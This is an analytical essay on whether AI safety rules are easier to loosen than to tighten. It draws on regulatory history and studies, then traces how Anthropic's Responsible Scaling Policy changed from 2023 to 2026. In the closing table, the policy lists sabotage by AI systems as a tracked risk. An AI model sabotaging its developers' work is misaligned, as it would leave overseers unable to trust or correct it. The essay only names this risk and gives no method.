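# Are AI safety rules easier to loosen than to tighten?

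## What it means for a rule to move only one way

AI safety rules are laws, government orders and company policies that aim to prevent serious harm by limiting how developers build, test, release and sell AI systems. Most are only a few years old. Governments and companies had to choose a default, the rule that applies first, before anyone knew much about the technology's risks. That choice matters less if people can correct it later, but many participants in the debate doubt that they can. Some expect rules that start too strict to stay that way, while others expect rules that start too weak never to catch up.

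Both groups have in mind a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. An upward ratchet means that rules tighten readily and seldom loosen, and a downward ratchet means the reverse. No rule can fit both descriptions over the same period, but company policies might fit one and statutes the other.

### Who makes each claim, and what for

The claim that rules ratchet upward comes mostly from critics of regulation. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Regulation Ratchet*, on Overcoming Bias, that bad times bring new rules while good times bring few repeals. Hoover Institution's *Regulations* (2026) describes the US regulatory system as "designed to keep expanding" and proposes that Congress approve the costliest rules and that a permanent office keep reform going between administrations. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces a cycle from the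 printing press to ChatGPT in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. It adds that US agencies avoid updating rules because doing so takes so many procedural steps, a condition known as ossification. It recommends legislating rarely and letting courts apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury. But ossification would also stop an agency from making a rule stricter, so it supports the weaker claim that rules get stuck, not that they ratchet upward.

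The upward claim fits a policy of "permissionless innovation", under which developers need no prior approval and governments mainly enforce existing laws. R Street's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) recommended that approach for AI. Winter and Bullock (2026) also worry about lock-in, but in *Radical Optionality* they expect powerful AI to need government oversight at some point. They want governments to hold off on strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, information and legal authority, partly because regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect".

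The claim that safety rules only loosen comes mostly from people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and it is usually about the promises that companies make about themselves. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that do not, and that the pressure to weaken its promises grows with the money at stake. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how loosening can also happen gradually. If each company considers only how much risk its model adds to what rivals have already released, each may accept a small increase, and the increases add up.

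In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the finding, notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Governments can retreat too. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes "a total reversal in the US federal stance" on AI regulation.

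People who believe in the downward ratchet tend to want binding law soon. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes further and argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all as hardware spreads, training methods improve and developers release dangerous models that nobody can recall. A legislature could then pass a stricter law that had no effect. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can be sure when that point will arrive.

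Winter and Bullock, like Barnett, say they want to keep options open, but the two sides disagree about which mistake can't be undone. Winter and Bullock think it is adopting a strict rule too early, while Barnett thinks it is going a long time without controls. The record of past rules bears directly on the first worry but less on the second, which is about both whether a rule can still be passed and what it could still achieve.

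Rules may also move in both directions, or hardly move at all. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a reply to Hanson, points to financial regulation, where interest groups and slack enforcement weakened the rules over decades, and concludes that "the ratchet goes both ways". If rules hardly move once in place, the starting default matters a great deal, and a weak initial rule is as hard to change as a strict one.

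### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a rule means changing it to require more, cover more or bind more firmly. Loosening a rule means the reverse, and includes delaying, waiving or not enforcing it.

Amending the text is the most visible way to loosen or tighten a rule. A legislature or company can also repeal a rule, or leave its wording unchanged and postpone the date it takes effect. An official may grant a waiver that excuses one company or country from a duty that still applies to everyone else. Narrowing a rule's scope keeps the duty the same but applies it to fewer companies or products. Enforcement can be weakened, through fewer inspections or smaller fines, without changing the text. Most of these changes have a counterpart that tightens the rule, such as an earlier deadline, a withdrawn exemption, a wider definition or more inspectors.

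To compare two versions of a company's safety commitment, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, treats a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly the wording obliges them (from "must" down to "may"), what they must disclose, or what follows from a given result. Even small edits can be material. If a policy promises tests for several dangers "including" cyberattacks, and the next version drops cyberattacks from the list, Zhu counts a material change, because the first wording guaranteed coverage of every item it named. Dropping an item from a list that began "for example" does not count. Zhu also has a separate category for commitments that survive only in a companion document or a non-binding list of recommendations, since a reader who saw only the new version might think they had been dropped.

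Some wording lets a company loosen its safety rules in practice without editing them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps, including pausing development. Under such a clause, a company can change its practice and decide not to pause without breaking its commitment.

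### Company safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Its safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The core of many frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably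 fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. A company can loosen such a promise at the "if", by raising the capability level that triggers it, or at the "then", by accepting a weaker safeguard or dropping the duty to stop.

### Who can change a rule

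Company frameworks are one of five relevant kinds of instrument, and different people can change each kind.

| Instrument | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's own executives and board |
| Executive order | The sitting US president, alone; so can any successor |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments; a court can strike the rule down |
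| Statute | In the United States, both chambers of Congress and the president (or two-thirds of each chamber without the president); in the EU, normally the Parliament and the Council, acting on a proposal from the Commission |
| Court ruling | A higher court, the same court in a later case, or often the legislature, by rewriting the law that the court interpreted |

A veto point is a person or body whose consent is needed before a rule can change. An executive order has one, while a federal statute usually has at least three, plus those added by committees and Senate procedure.

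Few people or bodies can block a change to a company's safety policy, and all of them are part of the company's own governance. The procedures vary, as the frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025 show. At Anthropic, under a version that it has since replaced, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that the company had set up. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviewed proposals and made a recommendation. Magic, a smaller developer, required board approval with input from outside advisers, who could not block a change.

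The law has begun to require AI companies to disclose changes to their safety frameworks, but it doesn't let outsiders block those changes. According to Zhu, California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, and companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Stelling and colleagues report that California can also fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but it could also give them a reason to promise less in the next version.

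A veto point, meaning a body whose consent is needed to change a rule, does not by itself favour either direction, because it protects whatever rule is already in force, strict or lax. For a rule to move only one way, change in one direction must require fewer consents than change in the other. Enforcement often creates this imbalance, because an agency that could never persuade a legislature to repeal a statute may be able to stop bringing cases under it. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed, also shifts the burden. One refusal is then enough to end the rule, so its supporters must get every consent to keep it.

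### Drift

A rule can also drift, which means its effect in practice changes because the world changes while the rule's text stays the same. The textbook case is a minimum wage that no legislature adjusts for inflation.

AI rules can loosen or tighten without anyone changing them. As an example of tightening, suppose that a country requires a licence for any machine with more than 100 units of computing power. When the law passes, an ordinary office computer has 4 units, and only a few laboratories own anything above 100. Hardware then doubles in power every two years. After ten years the ordinary computer has 128 units, and every office in the country needs a licence.

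Suppose the same law also contains a fixed list of safeguards for AI models. At the start, the best models can do ten dangerous things, and the safeguards cover nine of them. Some years later the models can do thirty, and the safeguards still cover the same nine. Coverage has fallen from 90% to 30%, so this part of the law has loosened without anyone amending it, even though the law now applies to far more people than its drafters intended.

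The licensing half of the example has real counterparts. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that, over time, more models could cross that law's fixed threshold for training computation. The law provides for a yearly review in which the state's technology department recommends new definitions to the legislature. The legislature still has to act on those recommendations, so the veto points remain.

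Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, explain why such gaps persist. In American politics, blocking an update is generally far easier than passing one and attracts less notice, so those who gain from drift can win by preventing any update. They find that drift is more likely where there are more veto points and where a rule has no automatic adjustment, such as indexing to inflation. In their cases, drift expanded welfare and disability insurance but reduced the reach of labour law and health coverage. Veto points can therefore keep a rule's wording the same while its effect changes greatly.

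### What would count as evidence of a ratchet

The simplest test is to count the changes in each direction, along with the serious attempts that failed. Twenty loosenings and one tightening would be evidence against the claim that rules only get stricter. The direction of changes alone proves little, though, because a rule that began very strict has more room to be loosened than tightened, and a company may have good reasons to drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs with their reasons.

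Speed is a better measure of ease than the number of changes in each direction. If a government needs four years to add a duty and one afternoon to suspend it, the rule is easier to loosen than to tighten, even if loosening and tightening happen equally often.

The events that trigger rule changes help distinguish an upward ratchet from a downward one. If rules ratchet upward, accidents should make them stricter, but long safe periods should not loosen them. If rules ratchet downward, competition or a change of government should weaken them, but new evidence of danger should not make them stricter.

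The last test is whether anyone later undoes the change. This test is the closest to the catch that stops a ratchet from turning back. A rule that tightens, loosens and tightens again fits neither claim, however large each change was. The answer depends on the starting date. Germany's nuclear policy looks like an upward ratchet if the history starts in March 2011, when the government responded to the Fukushima accident with a three-month moratorium that became, within months, a plan to close every reactor. A history that starts in 2002 includes a law to phase out nuclear power, an extension of the reactors' lives in 2010, and then the reversal of that extension. Béland and Powell, writing on social policy, argue that an analysis of change needs a stated time frame and a way of judging which changes are significant.

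Counting changes is least reliable as a measure of their significance. Deleting one sentence that commits a company to pause may outweigh twenty improvements to its reporting procedures, yet a tally would show twenty to one in favour of tightening. The total also depends on how finely the counter divides the text and how they classify mixed changes. Zhu records a commitment that moved both ways at once as weakened, with a flag, so a tally on those rules leans slightly towards loosening. *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2012) warns against attending only to big events, because small, creeping changes and decisions that nobody took can add up to a new system. Drift is the hardest to catch because it consists of inaction that is difficult to see, as *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) points out. A count of amendments would miss the drift in the invented licensing law,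 which was never amended during the ten years.

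## Why regulation might ratchet, and what general studies find

Robin Hanson gave the clearest version of the argument for an upward ratchet on Overcoming Bias in May 2010, when politicians were calling for stricter drilling rules after an oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. He reasoned that every activity goes badly wrong now and then. If people tighten rules after a disaster but never treat a long safe spell as a reason to loosen them, the rules accumulate. Hanson gave the example of hairdressing, which has had no big disaster in living memory, and asked when anyone had last used such a record to argue for weaker rules.

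Hanson concluded that people who hold both attitudes can already see where the rules will end up, so they might as well impose that level of strictness today. Anyone who would never loosen a rule, however long the safe spell, is in effect asking for a ban. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post about the credit crunch, Hanson suggested a psychological cause. Hindsight makes a crisis look foreseeable, so people imagine that regulators could have prevented it, and in bad times they feel that something must be done, whether or not the proposed remedy would work.

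The Incidental Economist accepted Hanson's logic but rejected his premise, arguing that interest groups, slack enforcement and drift loosen rules in quiet times. Hanson clarified the same day that he had claimed only that people's reaction to a recent disaster, or to the lack of one, pushes in one direction. Other forces might outweigh it, he said, so rules could still weaken.

That narrower claim is harder to refute, but The Incidental Economist's *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited* disputed it too, arguing that rules loosen on their own after safe years. It quoted a reader who pointed out that regulators relaxed limits on bank borrowing and accepted a wider range of securities as collateral at a time when the United States had not had a true banking crisis since 1929. The same reader, a doctor, said that his specialty had dropped some monitoring requirements because its techniques had become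 much safer. Loosening after a quiet period can therefore reflect either complacency or learning, and one can't tell which from the quiet period alone.

### A model with two states

A toy model, which neither side proposed, shows where they disagree. Suppose a rule is always either strict or lax. Each year a lax rule has probability *a* of turning strict, and a strict rule has probability *b* of turning lax. Over a long period the switches in the two directions must balance, so the share of time spent strict, multiplied by *b*, equals the share spent lax, multiplied by *a*. The rule is therefore strict for *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time.

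Let *a* be 0.04, so that a lax rule lasts 25 years on average before some disaster ends it.

| Yearly chance of loosening (*b*) | Average length of a strict spell | Long-run share of time strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 80% |
| 0.04 | 25 years | 50% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 33% |

The top row is a true ratchet, but even there a rule that starts lax has a 36% chance of still being lax after 25 years. The bottom row has the same response to disasters but is closer to what Hanson's critics describe. Hardly anyone denies that disasters lead to stricter rules, so the dispute is about *b*. Studies of how long laws and orders last give a rough idea of its size but don't explain it. A fixed *b* is also a simplification, because if memories of a disaster fade, the chance of loosening should rise with each safe year.

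### Regulatory fog

A rule can have no chance of being loosened even when no one lobbies to keep it and the regulator makes no mistakes. In *Regulatory Fog*, Warren and Wilkening (2010) attribute this to a lack of information. A rule changes how people behave, so the regulator can't see how they would behave without it.

In their model a regulator who cares only about the public oversees a single factory. In some years the factory finds clean production more profitable and would choose it anyway. In others it finds dirty production more profitable and will pollute unless a rule stops it. The factory's situation tends to persist from one year to the next but sometimes changes. To put numbers on this, let a year of pollution do $100 million of harm and let the rule cost $10 million a year. The factory has a 5% chance of switching each year, in either direction, and the regulator values next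 year's money at 90% of this year's. (The last two figures are the ones that Warren and Wilkening use in their own illustrations.)

Suppose the regulator learns at the end of every year whether the factory was inclined to pollute, even when a rule is in force. If it was, there is a 95% chance that it still is. The expected harm is then $95 million, so a $10 million rule is well worth having. If the factory was inclined to be clean, the expected harm is only $5 million, so the regulator lifts the rule. The rule therefore follows the danger with a lag of one year. It is in force half the time, in spells that average twenty years.

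Without that yearly report, the regulator can only estimate whether the factory would still pollute if the rule were lifted, because the factory runs clean under the rule in either case. The estimated chance that it would pollute starts at 95% in the rule's first year, falls to 67% by the tenth and 56% by the twentieth, and never drops below 50%. Lifting the rule therefore always carries at least an even chance of $100 million in harm, against a saving of $10 million a year for as long as the factory stays clean. With these numbers, Warren and Wilkening's formula makes permanent any rule that costs up to about $16 million a year, compared with $5 million under full information. This rule costs $10 million a year, so it stays permanently, even though with full information it should be in force only half the time.

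This effect depends on the rule being cheap relative to the harm. When a rule costs more, the regulator keeps it for a fixed number of years, lifts it to see what happens, and brings it back if the factory pollutes. For the most expensive rules, these trials come so often that regulation is less persistent than it would be with full information. Short-sighted regulators keep more rules permanently, because the benefit of testing whether a rule is needed comes later. A regulator who ignored the future altogether would keep any rule that cost up to $50 million. Warren and Wilkening cite a 1982 study by Janet Smith that fits this prediction, in which states whose legislators served longer terms were more likely to deregulate professional licensing.

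A regulator may be able to test whether a rule is needed without lifting it. Warren and Wilkening add a small experiment, which the regulator runs at extra cost while the rule stays in force. The experiment always fails if the factory would pollute, and succeeds some of the time, say half, if the factory would be clean. One success is therefore enough to lift the rule, while a failure leaves the regulator more worried but not certain. In the numerical example, the $10 million rule stops being permanent as long as each experiment costs less than about $8 million. An experiment half as likely to succeed would have to cost half as much to have the same effect.

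Small experiments can also mislead. When eight countries from central and eastern Europe joined the EU in 2004, existing members could restrict immigration from them for up to seven years, and only Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets at once. Forecasters had expected 5,000 to 17,000 people a year to come to Britain. By a strict count, 52,000 came in 2004 and 92,000 in 2006. Germany and Austria, the traditional destinations for these migrants, still restricted access to their labour markets, so even Britain learned little about what would happen if every country opened.

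American aviation provided a better natural experiment. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares, routes and entry for flights between states, but not for flights within a single state. Economists noticed that tickets between San Francisco and Los Angeles cost less than half as much as tickets between Boston and Washington, a comparable distance, with no discernible increase in risk or delay. A Senate subcommittee spent a day of its 1975 hearings on the comparison, and Congress deregulated the airlines three years later. Warren and Wilkening admit that direct evidence of regulatory fog is hard to find, almost by definition, but the rules did outlast their usefulness until someone could see what happened without them.

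Their model assumes that a single year without the rule reveals whether it is needed. This favours an upward ratchet because a mistaken lax rule is corrected quickly, while a mistaken strict rule is not. The assumption is reasonable for fares or routine pollution but much less so for rare disasters. An unregulated activity with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year has about an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one, so a mistaken lax rule can also go undetected for years.

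### Sixty thousand words like "shall"

Banking has the longest record of disasters and new laws for testing these ideas. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested her own earlier claim that Congress always legislates after a financial crisis and that the new law always adds to the old. Her explanation is that legislators who want to keep their seats must be seen to act while the public is frightened, even though that is when they know least about what went wrong. The new law is then hard to undo because Congress has many veto points and because companies that have paid to comply with the law defend it. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, described burdensome regulation as "a bit of a moat around our business".

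Romano took 25 major banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010 from a list kept by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. She classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91 or the global financial crisis of 2007–10, or within two years of the end of one. She measured strictness by counting binding words and phrases, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". The crisis-driven statutes averaged 1,220 of these, compared with 339 for the others. The crisis-driven statutes also contained nearly three times as many words like "if", "unless" and "except", which she used as a measure of complexity.

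She then applied the same count to a century of federal banking regulations. The regulations contained 363 binding words at the start of the Great Depression and 29,288 at the start of the 2007 crisis, and the total approached 60,000 by 2015. Over the whole century the count grew 5% to 7% a year, but the pace varied widely.

| Period | Crisis? | Yearly growth in binding words |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression and its laws | Yes | 12.0% |
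| 1961–76 | No | 10.3% |
| Savings and loan crisis and its laws | Yes | 2.4% |
| Global financial crisis and its laws | Yes | 10.8% |

After she allowed for the upward trend over time, crises were still associated with additional growth, but the years from 1961 to 1976 were not. In the year or two after a crisis-driven statute, regulations grew between 2.5 and 6.7 times as fast as after other statutes. This last result is fragile because some of her tests are significant only for the growth rate and others only for the change in words, and she says she cannot explain why.

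Banking rules have grown over time, which supports an upward ratchet, but the timing of that growth gives weaker support to Hanson's explanation. The rules grew almost as fast between 1961 and 1976, a period with no crisis and one major banking statute, as they did after 2007. The savings and loan crisis, in which more than 2,000 institutions failed, led to more statutes than the other two crises combined but very little growth in regulation. Romano suspects that party control matters, since Democrats held both Congress and the presidency when Congress passed the main laws after the other two crises.

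Word counts are also a poor measure of how tightly a rule binds. The largest fall in the century Romano covers came in the late 1990s, and within three years of the low point the count had passed its old peak. In 1999 Congress removed the Depression-era barriers between commercial and investment banking. When the economist Bryan Caplan endorsed Hanson's argument on Econlib (2010), readers objected that this kind of loosening was central to the financial crisis. Another reader replied that it was one cut during a general increase in regulation. Both can be right, because a rulebook can grow longer even if its most important limit is removed.

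In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) examined enforcement and supervision as well as law, and found a cycle instead of a ratchet. He studied ten famous booms and crashes, beginning with the South Sea Bubble of 1720. That crash left Britain with the Bubble Act, which barred anyone from forming a joint-stock company without Parliament's approval. Parliament repealed the Act about a century later, in 1825, after intense lobbying and at the height of the next bubble. The crisis of that year led to another round of reform. In nearly all ten cases, governments relaxed the rules or their supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash, usually after voters had replaced the party in power. Sweden's crisis in the 1990s fitted the pattern least, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions explain it.

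He chose his cases because they ended in spectacular crashes, so we can't tell from them how often a boom passes without any loosening. Later events gave his account some support. By 2018, as he noted in ProMarket, new appointees were taking a softer approach to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2007–10 crisis, and the Senate had voted on a bill to ease rules for small and mid-sized banks. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which elections alone can produce this pattern. In the model, competent politicians facing a polarised electorate take risks with regulation to signal something about themselves to voters. A boom can then bring looser rules even if everyone can see that a steadier policy would be better.

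### After the pandemic

The economic historian Robert Higgs proposed a weaker kind of ratchet in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, in which rules loosen after each crisis but stay a little tighter than before it. He argued, as the Hoover Institution recounts, that the US federal government took on new powers in both world wars and in the Depression, and gave up many of them afterwards, but never returned to its earlier size.

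Makridis and McLaughlin (2022), in *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, compiled yearly counts of the restrictions in all fifty states' regulations. They found that restrictions related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states, and that differences in income and demographics did not explain the gap between the parties. They interpret this as a ratchet, but everyone in the debate expects regulation to grow during a crisis. A ratchet also requires the rules to remain afterward, and the data end in 2021, when the pandemic was still going on.

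Nearly every state restricted gatherings and businesses in the first month of the pandemic, but many of those restrictions did not last long. According to the University of Washington's *Republican-led states lifted pandemic restrictions earlier, study finds* (2021), politics shaped the easing as much as deaths or case numbers did. States with Republican governors and more Trump voters eased their rules two weeks earlier than comparable Democratic ones.

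State legislatures then cut back the powers behind the restrictions. Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) reports that they adopted 191 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, all but 17 of which constrained it. Michelle Mello and her colleagues examined 65 laws in 24 states with limits that extend beyond the pandemic. Eleven states restricted officials' ability to limit religious gatherings, seven restricted their ability to close businesses, and five prohibited mask mandates. Other laws shortened how long a governor can declare an emergency without a legislative vote. Mello's group regards most of these changes as dangerous, though it sees some value in the procedural checks, such as requiring officials to explain their orders.

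The change had not reversed by June 2026, when Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reported that more than half the states had altered their public health powers since the pandemic and that many had weakened them. Those states ended up with weaker powers than they had in 2019, the opposite of what Higgs's account predicts. Makridis and McLaughlin counted restrictions on the books, while Mello's group studied the authority to impose them, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other, but the authority probably matters more for the next emergency.

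The pandemic also led legislators to lift more than 800 regulations, according to CEI's *What happened to never-needed regulations*. CEI, which favours deregulation, had campaigned for this. The regulations lifted included medical paperwork and limits on the areas that ambulances could serve. A crisis makes people reconsider whichever rules are in the way, and sometimes those are the strict ones.

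### American deregulation

The largest deliberate loosening of regulation on record in the United States began in the 1970s. It targeted economic regulations, which set prices and decided which companies could enter an industry. Officials under Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan, members of both parties in Congress, and the courts took part. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and later the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had controlled railways and trucking.

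Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that airline deregulation saved passengers about $12.4 billion a year in 1993 dollars. Average rail freight rates fell by 46% after inflation between 1982 and 1996, and deregulation accounted for at least a third of that. Deregulation had also cut rates for small truck shipments by about 17% by 1985. In the nine years after the breakup of AT&T, the price of an interstate long-distance call fell from 13.8 to 7.5 cents a minute, excluding federally mandated access charges. Some reforms went badly. Cable television prices rose after Congress stopped local governments from regulating basic rates in 1984, and California's redesign of its electricity market led to price spikes and bankrupt utilities.

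These results rule out the strong claim that American rules never loosen. They also count against the idea that a rule with powerful supporters is safe. Price and entry controls had benefited the regulated companies by keeping fares and freight rates high, but those companies lost the protection once economists had shown what it cost and politicians of both parties had found a reason to care. Success in one industry also made reform easier in the next. Alfred Kahn, who led the airline reform, credited its "demonstration effect" for the reforms that followed in trucking and railways.

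The comparison with safety rules is limited. In the same years the federal government was adding rules on health, safety and the environment. The case for scrapping price controls did not apply to these rules, since competition does not stop a factory from polluting. Presidents instead told agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of important new rules before issuing them. Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978 but left air safety rules in place. Reformers could also get evidence about fares quickly, because anyone could compare two ticket prices, whereas the benefit of a safety rule is harder to observe because it consists of accidents that do not happen.

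### What loosens a rule

Hanson's critics put lobbying first among the forces that weaken rules. Lobbying works because the cost of a rule usually falls on a few companies that each have a great deal at stake and can afford lawyers to follow every draft. The benefit may reach millions of people, but each gains too little to spend time on the rule. After a disaster the public pays attention and can outvote the industry, but a few years later the companies are often the only ones still attending the meetings.

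But companies don't always want looser rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* cites a 1981 study, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, which described how producers of high-sulphur coal shaped environmental standards to shut out cleaner, low-sulphur coal. The economist Bob Crandall coined the term "new source bias" for environmental rules that exempt established firms and apply in full to newcomers. Blankfein's moat is the same idea. An industry may fight a rule before it passes but defend it ten years later, when its companies have already paid for compliance departments and smaller rivals would still have to build them. Lobbying therefore makes some rules more likely to be loosened and others less likely.

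Competition between governments can loosen rules too. A state that stays strict after its neighbours relax may lose companies and tax revenue to them, and each state may relax its rules because it expects the others to. American states let banks from other states into their markets at different times in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Equitable Growth's *Are economic boom-and-bust cycles stronger when capital is more available?* describes how Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Emil Verner used the differences in timing to study the increase in lending that followed and its potential costs. Warren and Wilkening point out that having several governments can also keep a rule in place. If each would rather learn from a neighbour's experiment than risk its own, all of them may wait, and the rule lasts longer than it would have under a single authority.

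Fading memory loosens rules more slowly, and often without a vote. The doctor quoted by The Incidental Economist had also spent years in the military, and he saw the same sequence in both professions. People first stop enforcing a rule. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, someone writes a weaker one, and eventually the rule disappears. This is one person's observation, but it fits Dagher's banking cases, where supervision slackened during booms.

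Some governments have tried to make loosening more likely by requiring officials to remove one or more old rules for each new one. Hahn and Renda (2017), in *Understanding Regulatory Innovation*, reviewed such schemes in countries including Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia. None of the governments had shown that its scheme made the economy more efficient, and Hahn and Renda concluded that the requirement to remove rules was mostly symbolic. The restraint on regulation came from a second condition, that a new rule must not cost more than the rules removed. Even then, most removals saved little. In Britain, 5% of the rules the government removed between 2010 and 2015 produced 90% of the savings.

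## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework from an AI developer. Eleven more companies have since issued one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and keeps every version online, so outsiders can trace each change in the text.

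The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic had to apply the next AI Safety Level (ASL), a stricter set of safeguards. ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for some models in May 2025, was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it understood the risks better.

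Version 2.0 followed in October 2024, versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May 2025, and version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions came in the next five months. The last, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the earlier amendment procedure. The board approves changes, whether they tighten or loosen the policy, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't veto them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice.

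### The duty to pause and its exception

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, cited this passage in a comment to a sceptic as proof that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Mowshowitz quotes the passage from that comment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

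The exception for competitors was narrow at first. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven changes in version 2.0 but omits this one.

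Version 2.0 tightened some other parts of the policy. It added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. It also required Anthropic to show why a model was still well short of each threshold, where version 1.0 had relied on tests fixed in advance. But it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold buffer between the current model and the danger level.

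Both of those changes loosened rules that Anthropic had struggled to follow. In a review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) kept on its policy page, the company admitted four shortfalls, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and not designing its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests, that nobody could yet measure the buffer with confidence, and that the lapses posed minimal risk. Those may be good reasons, but Anthropic was able to move a deadline it had missed because it writes its own rules.

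### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 began with the ambiguity of its own thresholds. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial left the question open. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act while the US government was prioritising competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had judged its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

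The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February weakened the company's promises to stop and strengthened its promises to report.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No general duty; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Looser |
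| Competitors | Start from strict safeguards, and perhaps lower them if others lack equivalent ones | Start from weaker safeguards, and add more if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead | Looser |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in place | Required, subject to the exception for competitors | Maintained or improved whatever competitors do | Slightly tighter |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Looser |
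| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Looser |
| Other risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems | Mixed |
| Plans | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific goals, which don't bind the company | Mixed |
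| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too | Tighter |
| Outside review | Input from experts | A published review, compulsory in narrow circumstances | Tighter |

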